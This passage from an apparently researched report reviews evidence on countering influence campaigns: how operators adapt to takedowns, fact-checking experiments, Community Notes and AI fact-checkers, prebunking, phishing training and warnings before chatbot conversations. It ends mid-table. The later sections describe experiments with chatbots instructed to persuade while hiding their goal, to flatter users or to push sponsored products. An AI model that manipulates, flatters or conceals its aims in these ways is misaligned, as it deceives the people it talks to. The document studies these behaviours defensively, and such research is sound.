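Operators adopted new methods while defenders were getting better at detecting them, but that doesn't by itself show an arms race. AI became cheaper and more capable over the same years, so operators would have had good reason to use it even if nobody had closed their accounts, just as ordinary advertisers did.

The order of events supports the simpler explanation in at least one case. The website that Wack and colleagues studied apparently switched to AI before Linvill and Warren exposed it in December 2023, so the switch can't have been a response to their report. The United States has also cut back its efforts to expose foreign campaigns, while Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes operators becoming faster and more efficient over the same period. If operators had adopted new methods mainly because of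 American defences, the cuts should have slowed adoption. This is weak evidence, because platforms, AI companies and European agencies were still removing campaigns.

Some changes are harder to explain by AI making content easier to produce. Images became easier to generate between 2024 and 2025, but Stop News used far fewer of them after two companies had pointed them out. The timing suggests a reaction to exposure, although the operators may have preferred video, which was improving quickly. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* studied pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. It found that they had begun to behave more like people rather than flooding the site with mass-produced content, which one might expect when AI makes text easier to produce. The company thinks they did this partly to stand out among the mass of AI-generated posts and partly to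 escape bot detection, and only the second motive is a response to defence.

Operators' move to open models could likewise be a response to AI companies banning propagandists, or it could have happened because open models are free and have become good enough. The Russians behind Dark Clark kept using ChatGPT even though OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. They connected through VPNs, services that hide a user's location, and evidently found this easier than changing models.

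More than two years after Storm-1516 was exposed, it had still not fixed obvious weaknesses. Accounts that spread its stories were posting near-identical text, and its websites shared a page design. A language model could have reworded the posts for very little money. The most likely reason nobody did this is that removals disrupted the campaign too little to make it worthwhile. An arms race requires defences that give attackers a reason to adapt, and these removals seem to have given Storm-1516 very little reason.

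To separate the effect of disruption from cheaper AI and other general trends, researchers would need to compare disrupted campaigns with similar ones that defenders left alone during the same months. The study of spammers' banks made this kind of comparison between accounts that drew complaints and accounts that did not. Suppose video rose from 10% to 50% of the output of disrupted campaigns, and from 10% to 40% in the others. General trends would then explain about 30 percentage points of the rise in the disrupted campaigns, and disruption the other 10. The comparison would work only if defenders had not chosen to disrupt the campaigns that were already changing fastest.

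Platforms and AI companies are best placed to do this, because they often watch a campaign before they act. They could record its methods every week and vary the date of removal at random by a few days, though a delay would leave the public exposed for longer. Another comparison is possible because the marketing company behind Stop News also used ChatGPT to write ordinary commercial adverts. Removal is the likely cause if only the company's propaganda changed, but the AI tools it used are the likely cause if its adverts changed in the same way at the same time.

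Operators sometimes write down the reasons for their tactics. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably based in China, that asked ChatGPT to edit work reports showing how the operators thought about avoiding detection. AI companies could search such reports for methods that operators adopted or dropped because of a ban. The companies would have to read these reports sceptically, since an operator who exaggerates successes to a superior may also blame defenders for failures.

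## Fact-checking and the people whose claims are checked

Two teams, one in the United States and one in Italy, have chosen at random which politicians to warn or fact-check. Researchers can rarely do the same when disrupting influence campaigns, so these experiments are the most direct evidence on whether a defence deters people from misleading others.

A fact-check can make a false claim less convincing and also punish the politician who made it, by damaging their reputation with voters, party leaders or future employers. Politicians are easier to punish this way than spammers because they have reputations and careers to protect. Some of their false statements are honest mistakes rather than manipulation, and the experiments can only partly separate the two.

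### Warning letters to American legislators

In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) studied 1,169 state legislators in nine American states during the 2012 election campaign. All nine states had a branch of PolitiFact, which rates politicians' claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

Nyhan and Reifler randomly divided the legislators into three groups. Between August and October, they sent the first group three letters pointing out that PolitiFact was active in the state and describing how a bad rating could hurt a legislator's reputation and chances of re-election. The letters included two "Pants on Fire" ratings as examples. The second group received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, to test whether legislators became more careful simply because someone was watching. The third group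 received nothing. The second and third groups did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

The researchers could not check everything that 1,169 legislators said, so they counted those who received a PolitiFact rating of "Half True" or worse, and those whose claims someone questioned in a news article or blog post.

| Outcome | Warned (about 390) | Not warned (about 780) | One-sided p-value |
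|---|---|---|---|
| Poor PolitiFact rating | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) | 0.125 |
| Claim questioned in the media | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) | 0.042 |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) | 0.028 |

PolitiFact's ratings alone show no significant effect. The combined measure shows a significant fall of about 55%, but the test only checked for a fall. Its p-value is the probability of seeing a fall at least this large if the letters had no effect. A test that also allowed for the letters making things worse would double the p-value to 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The result also depends on roughly six people, because only about 11 of the warned legislators would have drawn criticism at the unwarned group's rate.

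Warned legislators appeared in the news about as often as the others and had about as many pages on their websites, so the letters do not seem to have silenced them. But they may have made fewer specific claims, which would have given fact-checkers less to criticise. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge this possibility but could not test it without analysing what the legislators said.

### Random fact-checks of Italian politicians

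In *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) analysed the statements of 55 mid-ranking Italian members of parliament, which they collected from the main news agencies over 16 weeks in 2021. Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation, let the researchers choose at random which of the 55 it would check.

Each week for ten weeks, a program picked out the statements that contained checkable facts, and Pagella Politica identified the incorrect ones. The researchers then randomly chose one politician who had said something incorrect the week before and had not already been chosen, and randomly chose one of that politician's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published its fact-check on the Monday and tagged the politician in two tweets. So that the other politicians would hear about it, the researchers ran video adverts in the two postcodes around the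 parliament building.

After a fact-check, politicians made 0.38 fewer incorrect statements a week, a difference of just over a quarter of a standard deviation. The average before the experiment was 0.67 a week. The effect lasted up to eight weeks.

Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway. Politicians entered the draw only after a week in which they had said something incorrect, and a more normal week tends to follow an unusually bad one. When the researchers compared the ten checked politicians only with others in the same draws, the effect shrank to 0.27. They also repeated the analysis 1,100 times as if Pagella Politica had checked other politicians from the draws, and never got an effect as large as the real one. Ten politicians is a small sample, but a pilot study and an analysis of Pagella Politica's ordinary work gave similar results. Together, the three data sets cover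 86 politicians, 20 of whom received a negative fact-check.

The effect on other kinds of statement shows what the politicians did instead. The table's figures for uncheckable statements are the total minus the checkable ones.

| Statements per politician per week | Average before | Estimated change after a fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.67 | −0.38 |
| Correct | 1.07 | −0.04 |
| Uncheckable | 50.4 | −6.1 |
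| All | 52.2 | −6.5 |

Mattozzi and colleagues conclude that politicians replaced incorrect statements with silence or with statements that nobody can check. The evidence for silence is stronger, though the fall in total statements is only marginally significant. After a fact-check, the number of uncheckable statements seems to have fallen by about 12%, but their share of the total rose because checkable statements fell by about 24%. Some politicians may still have swapped a particular false claim for a vague one, which can't be seen in weekly totals.

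The experiment therefore found deterrence when politicians fell silent and possibly substitution when they became vague. In both cases, voters hear fewer false statements but no more true ones. Mattozzi and colleagues argue that the change is probably good for voters if vague statements are less persuasive than specific ones. Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbot experiments suggest that vague statements are less persuasive, since facts and evidence persuaded people better than any other strategy. But vagueness also makes it harder to hold politicians to account.

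The politicians made no more correct statements than before, which suggests that they were not correcting honest mistakes. Mattozzi and colleagues think that each exposure harms a politician more than the last, as voters or party leaders lose patience. They point out that the effect was larger for politicians who had already received a negative fact-check in the previous year (0.36 standard deviations, against 0.22 for the rest). However, only two of the ten checked politicians had received one, so this is weak evidence.

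The experiment also can't show how much the existence of fact-checking deters politicians, because all 55 knew that Pagella Politica might check them. Suppose that this knowledge had already cut everyone's incorrect statements from two a week to one, and that fact-checks then cut the treatment group's to 0.6. The experiment would detect only the second fall, of 0.4, because the first would be the same in both groups. The American study has the same limitation, since PolitiFact operated in all nine states.

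The studies also leave it unclear whether fact-checkers deter anyone besides the people they check. In Italy, colleagues from the same party or parliamentary committee as a checked politician made no fewer incorrect statements afterwards. But the American letters seem to have worked by threat alone. The difference may be that the letters told legislators directly what a bad rating could do to them, while the Italian politicians only saw a colleague being checked.

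### What authors do after a Community Note

Most people who post misleading claims online are not politicians, and professional fact-checkers will never check their claims. The social network X, formerly Twitter, relies on its users instead. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note under the post only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful.

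Public notes lead some authors to delete their posts. The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* describes a study of 264,600 posts, which compared posts whose notes scored just above the threshold for publication with posts whose notes scored just below it. Authors were 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was public. The study, *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?*, attributes this mainly to authors' concern for their reputation and to social pressure. An earlier study with a similar method, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), found a larger effect, with the odds of deletion roughly doubling.

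A post may already have misled people by the time its author deletes it. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that a note cut the further growth in reposts by 55% for right-leaning posts and 42% for left-leaning ones, and that early notes worked better. But notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). If a note halves the remaining 20%, the post loses only a tenth of its total engagement.

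An author who deletes one post will not necessarily be more careful with the next. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note. For comparison, they used similar posts on which volunteers had proposed a note that X never showed. A first public note changed how many posts authors wrote by −0.1% (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 2.6%). The number of posts that a language model classified as misleading did not change significantly either.

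The accounts that had been the most misleading may have got worse after receiving a note. The top quarter wrote 10.2% more posts. Their misleading posts rose by an estimated 8.3%, but this was no longer significant after Chuai and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The increase was clearest among misleading posts that were neither political nor highly toxic, at 11.9%. Since Community Notes volunteers focus heavily on politics, these users may have moved to subjects where they were less likely to receive a note. Chuai and colleagues can't confirm this because they did not find a difference between this increase and the one for political or toxic posts.

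Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) disagree with Chuai about the volume of posts. In *From Labels to Behaviors*, they found that authors posted less after receiving a note and that audiences engaged less with their posts, although popular authors lost less engagement. A fall in posting of more than about 3% would be hard to reconcile with Chuai's results. Even if authors did post less, that would not show that a smaller share of their posts was misleading.

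The reputational penalty also seems to be small. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (Bobek and Pröllochs, 2025) tracked the accounts behind 3,516 posts and found no meaningful loss of followers after a note. People often follow an account because they share its politics, and they may not care much whether each post is accurate. An Italian politician who makes a false claim may have to answer to party leaders and journalists, while many X users answer only to followers who stay loyal. This may explain why fact-checks changed what the politicians said later, while notes mostly affected individual posts.

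### How AI fact-checkers work

Professional fact-checkers and volunteers can check only a small part of what people say. AI systems can check far more, usually in three steps. For example, someone might post, "This government has ruined the country. Unemployment has doubled since it took office." The system first looks for a checkable claim and picks the second sentence, because no statistic could settle the first. It then searches for evidence, such as official employment figures. Finally, a language model compares the evidence with the claim and gives a verdict, usually with a short explanation.

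Each step can fail. The system may miss a claim that the post only implies, retrieve nothing useful, or find a falsehood that someone has planted for chatbots to repeat. The model may also misread good evidence.

Many people already use AI to check claims. On X, users can reply to a post and ask the chatbot Grok whether it is true, and Grok normally answers within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted over 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

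Grok agrees with professional fact-checkers about as often as they agree with one another. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports Renault's latest figures, in which Grok 3 agreed with a professional on 57.9% of ratings and the professionals agreed with one another on 59.3%. An earlier version of *@Grok Is This True?* found a wider gap, 54.5% against 64.0%, in a smaller sample of 100 posts. Since professionals disagree so often, matching them is a modest standard. By June 2026, X was using a newer model, Grok 4.20, to write notes, so these figures may understate what current systems can do.

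AI fact-checkers seem to be weak at finding good evidence. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models had to pick which of PolitiFact's six ratings each claim had received, which is harder than telling true from false. They struggled, but did better when researchers gave them selected evidence.

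An accurate verdict helps only if readers use it well. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes an experiment in which a language model identified 90% of false headlines, yet its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false, and false headlines more when the model was unsure. Fact-checks by humans did improve discernment. In a more recent experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs meaningfully more accurate.

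AI can also help people who doubt something true. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts true. Perplexity's model agreed with 84.2% of a sample of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Volunteers wrote 2,981 Community Notes confirming posts in the study, but X does not display such notes, so Community Notes can't help in these cases.

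However, Grok's answers may do little to punish authors. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that only 7,745 of the 69,157 posts that users asked Grok about had attracted a Community Note, whether or not it was displayed. Wack and Warren note that Grok's replies often reach few people. When a reader learns from Grok that a claim is false, most of the author's audience never sees the answer.

### AI-written notes

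AI-written Community Notes can reach a post's whole audience because X shows them under the post. Since September 2025, X has allowed AI systems to propose notes, which are subject to the same human ratings as other notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these systems, which X's staff built.

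It starts with posts that users have questioned, for example by requesting a note or asking Grok whether the post is true. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a note that raters find helpful. Two versions of Grok then search the web and X, and each drafts up to three notes or decides that the post doesn't need one. Other models reject drafts that seem unhelpful or poorly sourced, or that resemble notes that failed before. The system checks a submitted note's ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems unlikely to succeed.

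In June 2026, this system wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed. Miller and colleagues report that AI writers helped raise the daily number of displayed notes by 86% in about a year. Human volunteers still matter, since 30% of the posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal.

Independent studies also find that raters like AI notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) found that X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher, and raters on the left and right also preferred them. The AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where authoritative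 sources may be harder to find.

Purnell found that raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. Some notes are also wrong. Columbia Journalism Review describes an AI writer that posted incorrect notes about the date of a video of the "No Kings" protests and later corrected itself.

### If AI checked every claim

AI could greatly increase the chance of exposure, which is very low when people do all the checking. Only 26 of the 1,169 American legislators in the study received a PolitiFact rating during its 11 weeks. Nyhan and Reifler expect politicians to become more cautious as fact-checking spreads, but they acknowledge that politicians might also become less sensitive to it.

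An example shows how both could happen. Suppose a politician gains 10 from a false claim and 6 from a vaguer version that nobody can check, and loses 50 if a fact-checker exposes the false claim. If the probability of exposure is p, the false claim is worth 10 − 50p on average. The politician will switch to the vague version once p exceeds 8%. If there were no vague version, the politician would keep lying until p reached 20%, then say nothing.

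In this example, more checking therefore leads the politician to replace false claims with vague ones. Raising p beyond 8% has no further effect, because the politician still earns 6 from the vague claim.

The deterrent could also weaken as fact-checks become common. If everyone receives them every week, voters may stop caring, and the loss from each exposure might fall from 50 to 3. A politician caught every time would still gain 7 from a false claim, more than from a vague one. Universal checking deters false claims in this example only if the politician loses more than 4 from each exposure. Mattozzi and colleagues expect repeated exposure to hurt more each time, but Chuai and colleagues found no significant change in how much authors posted after a second or even a sixth note.

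Errors in fact-checking also harm honest people. Suppose an AI checker flags 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones. A politician who makes a true claim then loses an average of 10 in reputation (20% of 50). If making the claim gains them only 8, an honest politician does better to be vague too. A cheap but unreliable checker could therefore reduce the number of true, specific statements, which Pagella Politica's careful fact-checks did not do.

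Politicians already have plenty of room to be vague. Of the 62,918 statements in Mattozzi's three data sets, only 2,257, or 3.6%, were checkable. Even a perfect AI fact-checker could not have checked the other 96%. To discourage vague claims, a tool would have to make them less rewarding, perhaps by pointing out that a statement contains nothing verifiable. Such a tool would need reliable measures of vagueness, which Mattozzi and colleagues call for.

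### Anonymous speakers

Fact-checks deter politicians mainly by threatening their reputations, and an anonymous account has little reputation to lose. People who run influence campaigns can replace a fake account once it is exposed. In the example above, that reduces the penalty for exposure from 50 to almost nothing, so they would not be deterred even if exposure were guaranteed.

The closest evidence, from verified accounts on X, is mixed. The researchers at the University of Rochester found that verified users were particularly quick to delete posts that received a public note, which suggests that people with more to lose respond more strongly. But Chuai and colleagues found that neither verification nor follower count significantly affected how much an account's owner posted afterwards. X also sells verification to subscribers, so a verified account does not always belong to someone who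 uses their real name.

Fact-checkers have to rely on denial against anonymous speakers, so they need to be quick. Suppose again that a false post is worth 10 to its author if it reaches its full audience, and that a note halves any remaining engagement. A note that arrives after 80% of the engagement leaves the author with 9. One that arrives after 10% leaves 5.5, which is less than the 6 a vague post would be worth, so the author would do better to drop the false claim even without punishment.

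AI has not yet made notes appear that fast. Purnell found that AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours to receive a final rating, against 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. AI can write a note within minutes, but X waits for human volunteers to rate it, and a note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X will display it. X could save hours by publishing AI notes immediately, but then incorrect notes would appear before anyone had checked them.

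## Warnings, prebunking and training

Fact-checkers can do little to damage the reputation of an anonymous account, but defenders can prepare its audience without knowing who runs it. They can refute a false claim before people hear it, teach people to recognise a manipulative technique, or warn them that a chatbot may be trying to change their minds. At best, most of these measures achieve deterrence by denial, which means discouraging manipulators by making them less likely to succeed. A warning that reveals what a campaign is trying to do can also turn people against the campaign.

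### Refuting a claim or teaching a technique

The psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961. Some American prisoners in the Korean War had chosen to stay with their captors, which many people blamed on brainwashing, and McGuire wanted to know how to make beliefs harder to change. He began with beliefs that almost nobody disputes, such as that people should brush their teeth. Someone who has never heard such a belief challenged has no practice defending it. His remedy was to present a weak attack on the belief along with an answer to it, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus.

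*Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a modern inoculation as a warning that someone may try to mislead you and a refutation of what they will say. In one study, researchers warned people that some political actors try to mislead the public about climate change, then gave them facts and arguments against the misinformation. This partly protected them when they later saw the misinformation in full.

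When one claim is refuted, a manipulator can switch to another that nobody has refuted yet. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) instead tried to teach people to recognize manipulation techniques, because very different falsehoods often rely on the same ones. This approach also avoids having to settle what is true. For example, a headline saying that a country must choose between better schools and less street crime presents a false choice, even though it makes no checkable false statement.

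The researchers made five videos of about 90 seconds, each explaining one manipulation technique with harmless, humorous examples. People watched one of these or a neutral video, then rated ten invented social media posts, some of which used the technique. The table shows the improvement, in standard deviations, in telling manipulative posts from neutral ones. "N.s." marks results that were not statistically significant.

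| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging what to trust | Deciding what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (n.s.) |
| False choices | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (n.s.) | 0.11 (n.s.) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

People became much better at naming the technique but improved less at deciding what to trust and share. Those decisions (the last two columns) matter more to a manipulator, because a reader who can name a trick may still fall for it.

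Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran two of the videos as adverts on YouTube. Within a day, some viewers saw a one-question quiz asking which technique a headline used. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen a video. The effect was 0.09 on a scale for comparing proportions, just under the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. An effect of 0.09 means that the share of correct answers was at most 4.5 percentage points higher among viewers.

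A quiz also prompts people to look for tricks, unlike a real feed. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* and found that training against emotional manipulation had only limited effects when people were browsing. But in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed real misinformation to 2,430 people in Britain on a simulated platform, and inoculation reduced engagement with it more than labels marking posts as false did.

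### Better judgement or more doubt

Some prebunking takes the form of a game. In *Bad News*, the best-known example, the player acts as a producer of fake news and learns the tricks by using them. *Good News about Bad News* reports a randomised trial in which the game improved people's ratings of the reliability of misleading headlines by 0.60 standard deviations. This was close to the improvement of 0.52 in an earlier study of people who had chosen to play.

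But players might rate false headlines as less reliable because they have learned to spot them, or because they now doubt everything. Psychologists use signal detection theory to distinguish these explanations. It assumes that each headline seems true to a reader to some degree, and that the reader believes those above a personal threshold. Discernment depends on how much truer the true headlines seem than the false ones, regardless of the threshold.

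Suppose a reader believes 69% of true headlines and 31% of false ones before training, and 50% of true headlines and 16% of false ones afterwards. By the theory's standard calculation, the reader's discernment has not improved, because the reader has only raised the threshold for believing any headline. The training would look successful only if the true headlines were ignored. Training that improved discernment might instead lead the reader to believe 77% of true headlines and 23% of false ones. False beliefs would fall by less, but the reader would be better informed.

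*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game this way. Where the true and false items were comparable, players became no better at telling them apart and more inclined to call everything false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* found much the same in new data. An earlier Indian study had instead found better discernment after the game, but *Re-examining the bad news game* repeated it with the headlines in a balanced order and found no significant change in discernment or general doubt.

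A larger analysis by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reached the opposite conclusion. It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people generally more sceptical. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis. Two of the meta-analysis's five authors, van der Linden and Lewandowsky, also worked on the YouTube videos, so they were partly assessing their own work, though with a method that their critics had recommended.

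The evidence is better for the videos than for the games. In the video trials, each manipulative post had a neutral counterpart of similar content and length, which makes it harder to mistake general doubt for discernment. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* also reports a specific effect. Training people to think about accuracy made them slightly better at judging false statements against climate action (0.11 standard deviations), but did not noticeably change how they judged true statements on either side.

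### AI-written prebunking

Claim-by-claim prebunking used to need an expert for every new rumour. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, had a language model write the refutations using official information about election security. Before the 2024 American election, they assigned each of 4,293 registered voters one of five rumours, about subjects such as voter fraud and hacked voting systems. Half read an AI-written refutation and half read an article about remote work. Everyone then read a persuasive article promoting their assigned rumour. Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, reports that the researchers adapted these articles from the right-wing site Breitbart.

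On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who had read about remote work, and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had read the refutation. The prebunking therefore stopped the article from increasing belief in the rumour but hardly reduced the belief people already held. Once people had refined the instructions, refutations that the model wrote without human review worked as well as reviewed ones.

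The difference of about half a point was smaller a week later, though still significant. The refutations also made people 0.19 points more confident in the national vote count, but Linegar and colleagues could no longer detect that effect after a week.

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that the same team ran just before the election. About nine-tenths of the 5,432 voters talked to a chatbot, and the rest read an article. The prebunking had the same content in both formats, and a control group in each received material on other subjects, such as making a plan to vote. The article reduced belief in the rumours about as well as the chatbot, at lower cost. The prebunking also made people less confident in election rumours it had not covered, so a manipulator would gain less by switching from one voting rumour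 to another.

Refutations that are easy to produce also help with timing, because a rumour that defenders can answer within the hour has less time to make the manipulator's effort worthwhile. But someone still has to get the refutation to people before the rumour reaches them, and AI does not solve that problem for defenders any more than it solves the manipulators' problem of reaching an audience.

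Estimates of how long protection lasts vary. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites a climate study in which inoculation still gave full protection after a week. Studies of computer security courses have found that the gains disappeared after one month, or after four to five months. Fading protection matters less against a rumour tied to an election day than against fraudsters, who can attack at any time and lose nothing if some attempts come before the protection has faded.

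### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

Many employers train their staff by sending them fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page explaining the mistake. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested such training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian medical centre. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, whose members saw only an error message.

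Training reduced the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The hospital's compulsory annual security course was no more effective. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year before.

One reason is that few people received much training. About 10% of recipients fell for a typical email, so the other 90% saw no lesson that month. Over half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training in fewer than a quarter of visits. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but Ho and colleagues point out that people who finish lessons may be more careful anyway. They also cite a trial at another organisation in which training worked no better than emails threatening consequences for failure, so the useful part of training may be the reminder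 that phishing exists.

The choice of email mattered much more than the training. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about a change to the vacation policy. The vacation email fooled 31.0% of employees with no training and between 29.9% and 32.0% of those in the four training groups. A phisher would need no new technology to switch from the first email to the second, only a better guess at what staff care about. The switch would raise the share of recipients fooled by 29 percentage points, about 17 times as much as training lowered it.

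Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, and an attacker may need only one of them. Suppose a phisher emails 50 employees, each with an independent 10% chance of clicking. The chance that nobody clicks is 0.5%. If training cuts each person's chance of clicking to 8.3%, the chance that nobody clicks rises to 1.3%. The phisher gets at least one click almost every time either way, so the training gives them no reason to stop.

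UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the researchers would rather organisations spent their training money on two-factor authentication and on password managers that don't fill in a password on the wrong website. Both work even when an employee believes a phishing email.

### Warnings before a conversation with a chatbot

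Short warnings about persuasive AI have produced larger effects than phishing lessons, at least in politics. For *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read a few-sentence warning that language models can have motives other than accuracy, that people can instruct them to persuade, and that they may present only one side.

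In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 tried to change people's views on housing, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, and a third group also learned which side Grok would take. Knowing the side made no significant difference. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

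The pooled estimate is that warnings reduced the shift in people's views by 2.06 points on a 100-point scale. People without a warning shifted by an average of 8.42 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter than to 48%. The two figures probably differ because the calculations weight the two experiments differently, so the true reduction for a new topic could be well below 48%. Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly.

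Lawmakers have so far preferred a simpler message. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label telling people this on 1,500 British adults in the week before the rule took effect. A chatbot that presented itself as campaign outreach argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers had chosen policies on which chatbots had been persuasive before.

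| What people saw | Shift towards the chatbot's side, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, at least 98% said so afterwards. The fuller disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal. People who read it mentally argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, although they kept talking for slightly longer than the control group.

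They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The AI label alone had no such effect. Disclosing intent therefore adds some deterrence by punishment to deterrence by denial, but only if public disapproval leads to fines or lost votes.

Warnings did much less against flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same banner with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

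Both banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people remained about as sure that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. The banners may still have had a small benefit, since the stronger one lowered people's sense of being right by 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02.

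A warning also had little effect in a shopping experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of a set of e-books as sponsored and invited 2,012 regular readers to pick one, which they could keep or exchange for a dollar. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot promoted them.

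The figure fell to 55.5% when people were told in advance that the chatbot would promote some books and those books carried a "Sponsored" label, but the drop was not statistically significant. Even a drop of 12 points, roughly the largest consistent with the data, would have removed less than a third of the chatbot's effect.

### Why some warnings work

A warning has to tell people something new, and the plain AI labels failed because they didn't. This requirement can't explain the other results, because the flattery banner and the sponsorship notice both gave relevant information. The warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments was, if anything, vaguer than either.

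People also need some way to use what they learn. If they know that a chatbot is meant to win their support for a housing policy, they can look for the other side of the argument. But learning that a book is sponsored gives them no reason to think it's bad, and in this experiment sponsored books were no worse on average, because the researchers had picked them at random. Readers lost nothing by taking the chatbot's advice, so they had little reason to resist it.

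Flattery may work through feelings that a warning banner does not change. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt just as understood and cared for with the warnings as without them. The researchers also suggest that people may accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them, or may think that having read about the problem protects them.

The choice of outcome measure could also affect the results. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that disclosure has often changed how people rate AI-generated content more readily than what they select or share. Participants who have just read that a chatbot will try to persuade them may also be reluctant to report that it succeeded, which would exaggerate the warning's effect on political attitudes. Orchinik and Rand's first experiment included a decision about where to donate $100, but it was one of five items in a combined score.

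*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that showed users a manipulative agent's tactics. The interface helped users resist, but some who were aware of the manipulation still did not challenge it. The paper suggests giving users a way to respond, such as a button that asks for evidence or another point of view.

### What the persuaders could not do

A manipulator who knows about a warning can plan for it. Almost none of the persuaders in these experiments could.

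| Experiment | Could the persuader adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|
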